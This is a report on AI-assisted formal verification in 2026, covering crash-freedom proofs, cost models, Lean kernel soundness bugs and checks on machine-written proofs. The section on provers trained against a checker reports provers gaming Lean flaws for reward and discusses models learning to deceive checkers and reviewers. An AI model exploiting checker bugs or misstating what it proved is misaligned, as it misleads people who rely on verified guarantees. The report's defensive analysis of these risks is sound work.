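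The model does not cover errors that arise when several threads run at once, errors in dynamic linking (where a program loads its libraries as it starts) or faulty hardware. Verifying multithreaded programs is a problem for the whole field. According to the essay on cyber resilience, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack good methods for reasoning about such programs.

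Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. In a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), Anthropic concedes that most users have x86 or ARM processors and link dynamically with glibc, a larger C library than musl. Compiling the same source for x86 produces different instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The proofs don't guarantee that x86 builds are free of crashes, but they are still good evidence, because most memory errors come from the source code and Claude would have had to fix them for RISC-V too.

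The common case, glibc on x86, is much harder, as Leip's own project shows. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began in mid-September 2026 to build a Lean model of Linux programs on x86, using frontier models guided by experts. With glibc, a simple C program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main function starts as it does with musl on RISC-V. One of the functions it calls before then is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. That function has 14 instructions and 4 branches in musl for RISC-V, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in glibc for the processor Zellic chose.

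By the end of October, the team had a proof covering one complete program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. It shows that every run that reaches the main function ends in the specified way. The theorem does not rule out crashes during glibc's start-up, and it assumes one processor model, a single thread and static linking. One program is far short of 123 libraries, but the proof took only about six weeks.

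### Who checks the specifications

People have to trust the RISC-V model, the Linux model, the definition of a normal exit and the 239 entry points. The entry points are short, and people wrote them before the project began, so an AI could not choose easy targets. The models are larger, but all the theorems share them. Leip makes the same argument for x86, where people have to check the model only once and each program adds only a short statement of its own.

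Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that proofs about machine code reduce what people must trust, but considers the remainder still huge. Keles also argues that a proof that no bug exists is harder to check than a bug report, because anyone can run the reported input and watch the program fail, while few people can review the definitions a proof depends on. When formal verification was rare, a project's reputation and years of peer review gave some protection against trivial theorems. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and reviewers cannot keep up. Keles proposes that people name the properties they have proved instead of saying "formally verified software". By that standard, Anthropic and Theorem did fairly well, and Keles credits them with stating their limitations and trusted base.

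In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar view from commercial practice. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. The crash proofs are consistent with this argument. They could cover 123 libraries because one specification fits them all, whereas proving that each library does what it is meant to do would require a separate specification for each.

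### An earlier estimate of the cost

The essay on cyber resilience tried to predict how much software people could verify with AI's help. It starts from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code and whose proof took 20 person-years. Studies of seL4 and similar projects suggest three relationships: the effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification grows in proportion to the code. Together they imply that effort grows with the square of the code's length:

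```
effort = P × (n / L)² ÷ speed-up
```

Here P is 20 person-years, L is 10,000 lines, n is the length of the new program, and the speed-up is how many times faster AI makes the work. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long as seL4, so it takes 10² = 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. A tenfold speed-up reduces this to 200 person-years, which is five years for a team of 40 even if they divide the work perfectly.

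The essay suggests several widely used programs as candidates. Applying the formula to its line counts gives these efforts in person-years:

| Program | Lines of code | Without AI | 10× speed-up | 100× speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (runs virtual machines) | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 |
| libcurl (transfers data over networks) | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 | 44 |
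| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 49 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Because effort grows with the square of a program's length, a hundredfold speed-up from AI lets people verify a program only ten times as long on a fixed budget. The essay assumes that nobody would spend more than 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the effort that went into Linux up to 2008. On that budget, the formula allows about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. It predicted speed-ups of 3 to 10 times over the next few years unless somebody made a major effort.

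As noted in the essay, the formula has a weak basis. Its scale comes from a single project, and it leaves out the effort of writing the specification. seL4's developers believed they could repeat the work in 8 person-years, and using that estimate would by itself cut every figure in the table by 60%.

### Why the 2026 result does not test the formula

Anthropic and Theorem's result does not refute this estimate, because they proved a different kind of property than the seL4 project did. Their report lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for a year, the proofs for 123 libraries would have taken 15 person-years, less than seL4 took. But seL4's specification describes what the kernel does in response to each request, so it grows with the code. The formula's square comes from that growth, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for the crash specification, which is the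 same sentence for a small library and a large one.

The effort also depends on how the code is divided into programs. A library of 1,000 lines takes 0.2 person-years by the formula, so a hundred of them take 20, while a single program of 100,000 lines takes 2,000. The extra effort represents the interactions between parts of a large program, which separate libraries don't have. Even if the formula were exactly right, a hundred small proofs would be little evidence that one large proof is feasible.

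The kinds of effort also differ, since the essay counted human experts' time, while most of the effort in 2026 was computing. A tenfold or hundredfold speed-up is an awkward description of a process in which people write specifications and wait for a model to finish.

Better evidence on speed comes from tasks for which someone can estimate the human effort. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook, from Rocq to Lean. This took about 2 person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, which is about 350 times faster. This speed-up is probably near the upper end, because the material is well understood and already existed in formal form. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours with Claude, compared with several months by hand. If "several" means three to six,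 the work went 20 to 45 times faster in elapsed time. Both figures are above the essay's most plausible range.

Testing the formula directly would require a full specification of one large program. The crash-freedom proofs could provide a partial test, because comparing the lengths of 239 proofs with those of their programs would show whether these simpler proofs grow in proportion to the code or faster.

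### Upkeep, performance and who pays

Verified software has often failed to find users. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, took ten years to develop and has seen little adoption. Its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. Programs compiled with CompCert, a verified compiler, can run slower than those compiled with other compilers, because CompCert's developers have not verified the most aggressive optimisations. Firefox's developers found that the generated code of HACL*, a verified cryptography library, did not match their style. All three examples come from the essay on cyber resilience.

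Verifying the machine code of an existing library avoids most of these problems. The function names and code style stay the same, the speed changes only where a bug fix adds a check, and users don't need to know that a proof exists.

Upkeep is a bigger problem. Changing one line of C or updating the compiler can alter instructions and addresses throughout the compiled program. The proof about the old program remains correct but no longer applies to the one that users install. For source-level proofs, developers have begun to treat this as ordinary maintenance. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a shared effort in which thousands of proofs run automatically whenever the code changes. Here, the proofs run to hundreds of thousands of lines per entry point, so maintainers would need to pay for an AI to repair them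 after each change. A free model could be most useful for this work, because maintainers who release a new version every month need a cheap prover more than a brilliant one.

Anthropic paid for the first round of proofs. Everyone who uses libexpat benefits from a proof about it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay, and the maintainers, often volunteers, do whatever work is left. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone must still review the specifications and patches.

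### Signal Shot and the proofs about Signal

Another approach is to concentrate on one widely trusted program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites Signal Shot, a project presented by the Beneficial AI Foundation that targets the messaging app Signal, as an example of efforts to verify a major application from end to end. Proving that such an app never crashes would not establish what users want to know, which is that nobody else can read their messages.

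In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of that kind for libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes the system of AI agents that produced them. One agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the human-approved specification. The theorems include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that the conversation becomes secure again after a theft. Researchers had already proved such properties of the protocol's design. The new proofs connect them to unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use.

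The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is more than twice the length of seL4's code, and cryptographers have to read it carefully. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one conversations and leave out the rest of libsignal. The app's contact lists, notifications and screens are even further from being verified, and an attacker who can read the screen can see messages without breaking the protocol.

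### What a free prover could do

All the large cases used closed models. Claude wrote the crash proofs and the Lean copy of CPython, and DeepMind's agents run on Gemini. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an open-weight prover can write proofs about compiled programs of this size.

The text of the proofs would be cheap to generate. If a line of proof averages 10 tokens, 180 million lines come to 1.8 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's output price of $0.60 per million tokens, they would cost $1,080, or about $9 per library. The real cost would be much higher, because a model also uses tokens for reasoning, rereading its work and failed attempts. But even a hundred times as much would be about $900 per library, which many companies would pay for a component they depend on.

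It is harder to judge whether free models could write these proofs. A proof of 600,000 lines would fill Leanstral's context window about 30 times, so the model could process only a small part at a time. Someone has to divide the program into pieces, state what each piece guarantees to the others, and change those statements when one turns out to be wrong. The pieces look manageable. Many are routine facts about arithmetic on machine words, and Eureka proved nearly all the individual conditions it was given from real verification projects. So a free model could probably do much of the detailed work if a person or a stronger model supplied the plan, but it is unclear whether it could do the planning. Leanstral is also at a disadvantage because Mistral AI trained it on Lean, while the crash proofs are in Rocq. This affects a general-purpose model less.

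Published work makes later proofs easier. DeepMind has released its Lean development, including the ARM model, and Zellic has released a preview of its x86 model and the vocabulary for stating theorems about it. These parts take expert judgement to write, but every later proof can reuse them, so a maintainer with a free prover no longer has to start by describing a processor. Both are in Lean, so they suit existing free provers. Developers could also train provers on the millions of lines of proof where the licence permits, since training on proofs about code helped Goedel-Code-Prover.

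Repairing a proof after a small change to the program is probably the most realistic use of a free prover today. The invariants and the division into pieces already exist, most of them still hold, and Lean or Rocq reports which steps have failed. A closed model could write the first proof at a company's expense, and maintainers could then update it on their own computers. Nobody has yet shown this working for a compiled library through a year of releases.

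## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture, which had then been open for almost a century, concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a disproof would have to show that some number never does. Kumar's proof did not show this, because it relied on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

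skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the overflow in Lean's runtime in April, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The team pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

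*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the false disproof was a stunt for the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a proof checker that is itself verified. Kumar was not trying to fool mathematicians for long, and anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the trick.

### From one contradiction to every theorem

In Lean, False is a proposition that no rule can prove. Someone who nevertheless has a proof of it can prove anything else in one line:

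```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

The line works by case analysis. A proof that uses "A or B" has to handle two cases, one in which A holds and one in which B does. There are no ways to prove False, so a proof that starts from False has no cases to handle and is already complete. P can be any statement, including "the Collatz conjecture is false", "the Collatz conjecture is true" and "this decompressor never reads outside its memory".

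The last example matters most for software security. An honest programmer was very unlikely to run into this bug by accident, but a supplier who wanted to sell vulnerable code as verified could have used it to attach a false proof that passed Lean's check.

### What the kernel failed to check

The flaw was in the code for inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. A simple example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

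```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

In Lean's terminology, this type is nested because Tree appears inside another inductive type, List. The kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type that merges the two definitions. List has one parameter, the type of its elements, and the elements appear in the merged definition. Other types have a "phantom" parameter, which appears in none of their parts. Such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. A meaningless argument could therefore get through and lead to a proof of False. The repaired kernel checks these arguments too.

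Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, checks the arguments and would have rejected the bad one. The bug could be reached only through a metaprogram (Lean code that constructs other Lean code, as tactics do) that passed the definition directly to the kernel. The team classes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Still, the kernel is supposed to catch errors made by the rest of the system, and in this case it missed one that the front end checks for.

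### Why a second kernel did not give full protection

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did check the phantom arguments, but it had an unrelated flaw in how it handled projections, which take one component out of a structure. The disproof exploited both this flaw and the one in Lean. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the disproof passed only a slightly outdated version.

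Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

Checking a proof with more kernels helps against an attacker, but far less than it helps against honest mistakes. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one mistaken proof in a million, and their flaws are unrelated, it is reasonable to expect both to accept only one in a trillion. An attacker chooses the proof, however, so the relevant number is the chance that each kernel has any exploitable flaw. If that chance is 50% for every kernel, an attacker can hope to defeat two kernels in 25% of cases and five kernels in about 3%, provided that the flaws can be combined in one proof.

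The kernels also share flaws. Lean4lean's developers copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, including the bug. Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for the patched version that Comparator, the tool it recommends for untrusted proofs, did not stop the disproof either. Comparator runs the official kernel, and Lean's *Comparator* lists nanoda as an optional addition.

### The other flaws of 2026

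The Collatz bug was one of many. On 22 July, six days before fixing it, the developers repaired a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. The flaw let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept an invalid proof if both ran in the same process. Lean (2026) points out that such a program could already fake a proof in more direct ways, and that comparator was unaffected because it runs the kernel separately.

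Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes for version 4.33.0, released in August. They include fixes for five soundness bugs, two of which were the bugs from July. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. The notes for version 4.33.1, also released in August, describe further flaws, some of which OpenAI's unreleased models had found or exploited (Lean, 2026).

One of these came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never wrongly reports that they are equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that they are. The kernel stored positive results by grouping equal expressions, so once it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them, even though the test might not have found them equal. The result therefore depended on which pairs the kernel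 had tested earlier, and a carefully built input could exploit this inconsistency to prove False. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has tested.

| Fixed | Location of the flaw | AI involved | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel, opaque definitions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel, nested inductive types | Yes, model not named | An up-to-date nanoda |
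| 21 August | Kernel, test for whether something is a proposition | OpenAI internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, remembered equalities | OpenAI internal models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Runtime, overflow of a 32-bit counter | None named | Nanoda |
| September | Compiled string function | GPT-5.6 | A check of the proof's axioms |

The kernel relies on Lean's runtime to manage memory and on GMP, an outside library, for arithmetic with large numbers, so a flaw in either can also make the kernel accept a false proof. Some Linux releases of Lean had used an old version of GMP with bugs that could produce wrong results.

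These results make an earlier comparison of Rocq and Lean look unreliable. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and some in independent Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. These counts are weak evidence that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's, because they depend on how long the model searched each system, how many features each kernel has, and whether two proofs based on one mistake count once or twice. One model's failure to find a bug also doesn't show that none existed. Some of the bugs that stronger models found in Lean that summer were not new, so the March search had probably missed some.

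### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits found a flaw outside the kernel while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a low-level function that extracts part of a string of text. Lean has a logical definition of the function for use in proofs and a fast compiled version. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

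Normally a proof uses only the definition, but a tactic called native_decide lets Lean accept a claim if compiled code evaluates it as true. Trail of Bits combined the two to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report, but removing the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code took five days.

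The kernel worked correctly. The native_decide tactic adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean lists that axiom when a user checks which axioms the theorem depends on. Comparator rejects such a proof unless the user has permitted the axiom. But a maintainer who verifies programs with bv_decide has to permit such an axiom, because that tactic also runs compiled code.

### What belongs in a kernel

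Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Paulson objects that Lean and Rocq build too much into their kernels, including inductive types and recursive functions, but says the post is not meant to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Isabelle's kernel has no special rules for these. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler notions and must give the kernel a proof that each construction works. If that code contains a mistake like the one in Lean, the construction normally fails with an error instead of producing a false theorem. HOL Light, a proof assistant built on the same principle, has a kernel of about 500 lines.

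HOL Light's approach has drawbacks. It has to justify each step of a calculation separately, which is slow, while Lean's kernel can evaluate a function directly. Lean keeps a complete proof term for every theorem so that other programs can check it, and these terms would become enormous if they recorded every step. Many users of Lean and Rocq also want their proofs to contain programs that a computer can run.

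Lean's history supports Paulson. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker in Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. To make the Lean 4 kernel faster, the developers added large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections, and the bugs of 2026 involve all three. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody searched Lean 3 for bugs with anything like the models of 2026, but it suggests which parts of a kernel deserve suspicion.

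The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, has chosen to add more checks rather than make the kernel smaller. Between September 2026 and February 2027, it plans to add a command that exports a project and rechecks it, with a "paranoid" option that uses every kernel shipped with Lean. It also plans to include comparator in the standard download, support new independent kernels and work with AI companies that have access to next-generation models. These measures do not address Paulson's main point, because additional kernels for the same complicated logic must implement the same complicated features.

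Breitner's lean-inductive-models comes closer. It translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits of the remembered equalities. It takes only about 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib, which weakens the argument that Lean must handle these types in the kernel to be fast enough.

### The public arena of checkers

Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean kernels, in January 2026. Each checker receives valid and invalid exported proofs and has to tell them apart. A month later the arena had five checkers, and Breitner (2026) reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that writing the tests had exposed problems in two of them. By late November the arena listed 36 entries, several of them variants of one another, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly.

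The official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. Nine other checkers each accept between one and six invalid proofs. Accepting an invalid proof is much worse than rejecting a valid one, so a user who picks a checker for its novelty could be worse off than with nanoda.

Speed is no longer a reason to skip the second check. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib. The fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds and passes every test.

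A perfect score is limited evidence, however, because the 97 invalid proofs cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and the next exploit will presumably use a different one. In February Breitner also noted that there was no clear specification of what a checker should do. If checkers are simply expected to match the official kernel, other programmers may copy its errors. For this reason, the arena leaves 30 tests without a correct answer, and good checkers disagree on many of them.

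### Provers trained against a checker

A prover rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts can earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, confirm that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gained credit for at least three benchmark solutions through a flaw in Lean's front end. But *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit of Goedel-Prover-V2 and a small version of Kimina-Prover that found no successful proofs of this kind.

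Group-relative rewards make the problem worse because they give rare successes the most weight. If a theorem is far beyond the prover's ability and the only successful attempt in the group uses an exploit, training pushes the model strongly towards that exploit. Unlike a trick that fools only one software test, a proof of False earns the reward on every problem in the training set.

A prover would probably find other flaws this way before it found a kernel bug. The Collatz exploit required sending an odd definition directly to the kernel, which a model that writes only ordinary tactic proofs can't do. An agent that edits files and runs commands, as Leanstral did in training, has more opportunities, but it also has easier ways to cheat, such as changing the theorem. Faults in the software around Lean are also easier to exploit. *Prover Agent* (2025) stopped checking proofs through a fast interface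 to Lean, partly because of a bug in it, and ran full builds instead.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use patched versions of Lean, inspect the axioms behind each proof and make the check that determines the reward as strict as possible. Checking proofs with a fast second kernel now takes little extra compute. Developers could also give the prover some statements they know to be false. A prover that "proves" one of them has found a flaw, and so has one that proves both a statement and its negation. These tests would miss a model that used its exploit selectively, but they would be an easy way to detect cruder cases.

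If a prover with open weights has learned to exploit a flaw in Lean, every downloaded copy keeps that tendency after Lean's developers fix the flaw. People who keep an old version of Lean because their prover knows its lemma names also keep the old kernel. They can still write proofs with it, but they should export the proofs and check them with a current kernel, if it can read the format.

The LessWrong post sets out a $256 bet on how serious this will become. Max, who has about eight years' experience in formal methods, expects that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert discussion before someone finds the flaw. Max argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that a model trained to get past both Lean and human reviewers could become very good at deception. Max is unsure whether OpenAI's models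 found their Lean bugs because researchers asked them to, or while cheating in training.

Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but bets against Max. Any exploit of the kernel has to pass through the exported file, which contains only data and can't run code on the reader's computer. Experts can inspect the file's definitions in many ways. For example, writing the bad definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean source immediately produces an error. Thomas's argument is convincing for a short proof but weaker for one with millions of lines, as Thomas partly concedes. It is weaker still if the flaw is in the definitions behind the theorem rather than in Lean.

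### Whether cheap bug-hunting makes kernels safer

The flaws discovered over the summer were already in Lean's kernel, so finding them did not make it less sound, and anyone who had found one privately could have used it. Publishing them led to fixes within hours or days, new tests for every other checker, and extra checks inside the kernel that may stop undiscovered bugs. Because a kernel is small, the number of serious flaws left should fall, unless new features or hurried fixes add more.

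After each kernel fix, anyone can run old proofs through the new kernel and find out which ones fail. This is an advantage over most software, such as a web server, where an attacker may have used a flaw to steal data long before the patch arrives. Rechecking Mathlib takes minutes. Anthropic and Theorem's crash-freedom proofs will take longer, but it is still practical for a company that relies on such proofs to repeat the check.

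Easier bug-hunting probably makes current kernels stronger, but leaves people who rely on old versions, or on a single kernel, easier to deceive. So far, this risk has little to do with free provers. All the models named in connection with these bugs were closed, and finding a mistake in a kernel's C++ code takes more skill at reading programs than at proving theorems. A free general-purpose model may be able to do the same work, but nobody has published a comparison on these bugs. Lean's developers also get help from OpenAI's unreleased models, which attackers cannot use.

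## OpenAI's release of 722 papers and what their Lean code proves

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its AI models. About 290 of the results came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that in around 38 of these cases Lean hasn't checked the paper's main theorem, because the code doesn't state it. OpenAI had never said that the code always did. Buzzard's impression is that the company decided to publish while some formalizations were incomplete, and included whatever code it had.

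Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Multiplicity is a number that measures how complicated a geometric shape is near a point, using an algebraic object called a local ring. The conjecture is that this number never goes down when one passes from one local ring to another by a well-behaved ("flat") map. The paper covers every case, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but someone who ran the file without errors could easily conclude that Lean had checked the whole conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, believes there is the same gap in the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a well-known problem about describing spaces algebraically.

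The release is too large for people to check in the usual way, since a mathematician can need months to be sure of a new proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

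Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Buzzard, the withdrawn papers had a sign error and no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the Lean code made a difference, because about 60% of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five.

### Four questions about a machine-written proof

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

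1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied all four tests to OpenAI's release, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

Software can do most of the work on the last three questions, but comparing the statements requires a reader. Slightly rewritten, Buzzard's example is:

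```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A two-line theorem refutes it:

```
theorem refuted : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
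```

This takes a supposed proof h of the statement, applies it to 0, 0, 0 and 3, and reaches a contradiction. The correct statement requires x, y and z to be positive.

This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so any attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the error. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author required positive numbers but wrote "for some n ≥ 3" instead of "for every n ≥ 3". Fermat's proof for n = 4 would then be enough, and Lean would accept a theorem named FermatsLastTheorem that covers only one of infinitely many exponents.

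Code can also state a theorem correctly without really proving it. An author can declare the claim as an axiom, then cite that axiom as the proof. Lean compiles such a file, so the user has to check which axioms the theorem depends on. In comparator's sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, only the three standard axioms are permitted.

Ruling out a kernel bug has become easier since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In Lean 4.35.0, a single command rechecks a project with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote one of them and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as written. A screenshot of a checked proof is weak evidence, because Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also showed Lean's usual blue check marks.

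### Statements that run to thousands of lines

A Lean expert can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements are much longer. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is about which features of certain geometric spaces come from polynomial equations. A contributor has submitted a formal statement of it to Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures. The statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts it uses. An error in any of those definitions could change what the statement means.

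Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The theorem is stated in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and that file imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of these lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

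Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some errors. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would still accept the proof, so someone has to read the definitions to rule out that kind of error.

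### Rerunning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

By contrast, the theorem statement in Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, but few people have a computer that can rerun the check of its proof.

Anthropic started the run on 7 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the statement of the goal. Dozens of Claude agents did the rest, following a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof. In earlier attempts the agents had lost track of the project, so this run used Prove2Me, a platform that records every theorem statement and its dependencies. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and caught several false ones. A false intermediate statement can waste time but not invalidate the result, because Lean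 would not accept a proof that depended on it.

The agents finished on 17 August with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Comparator confirmed that the final statement matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nanoda also accepted the proof.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard tried to compile it in a sandbox but quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on this machine, the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The code is public, so anyone with a similar machine can repeat the test, but Buzzard, an outside reviewer, needed hardware from the company whose claim was under review.

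The crash-freedom proofs for open-source libraries are longer in total, but each entry point has its own proof, so a company that uses one library can recheck only that library's proofs.

The model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was closed. Anthropic describes it as an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and says it produced about six billion tokens. That is around 460 tokens per line of the finished proof. Six billion tokens would cost $3,600 at DeepSeek's output price, so price alone would not stop someone from attempting such a proof with a free model. But nobody has shown that a free model can organise a proof of this size.

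### An audit of 26 Lean files

Few people have published answers to all four questions about their own work. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* is an exception, in which a website written by AI describes its audit of the 26 Lean files behind pages that called their results machine-checked. Two of the original files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the site had said they didn't use. The theorems were still correct, because only the library code behind them had changed. The files in their final form passed all six checks with Lean's kernels.

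The more serious problems were in the site's text, where thirteen statements claimed more than the files proved. The audit also listed twenty possible discrepancies to deal with later. In most of those, the file proved a result about its own definition, but the page described the real thing that the definition stood for. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed some errors or reported false ones. But a kernel could not have found any of these problems, because it checks only the Lean code.

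### Specifications that promise too little

The same errors occur in proofs about software. Suppose a bank wants to guarantee that no account is ever overdrawn, and an AI returns this theorem:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount := Nat.zero_le _
```

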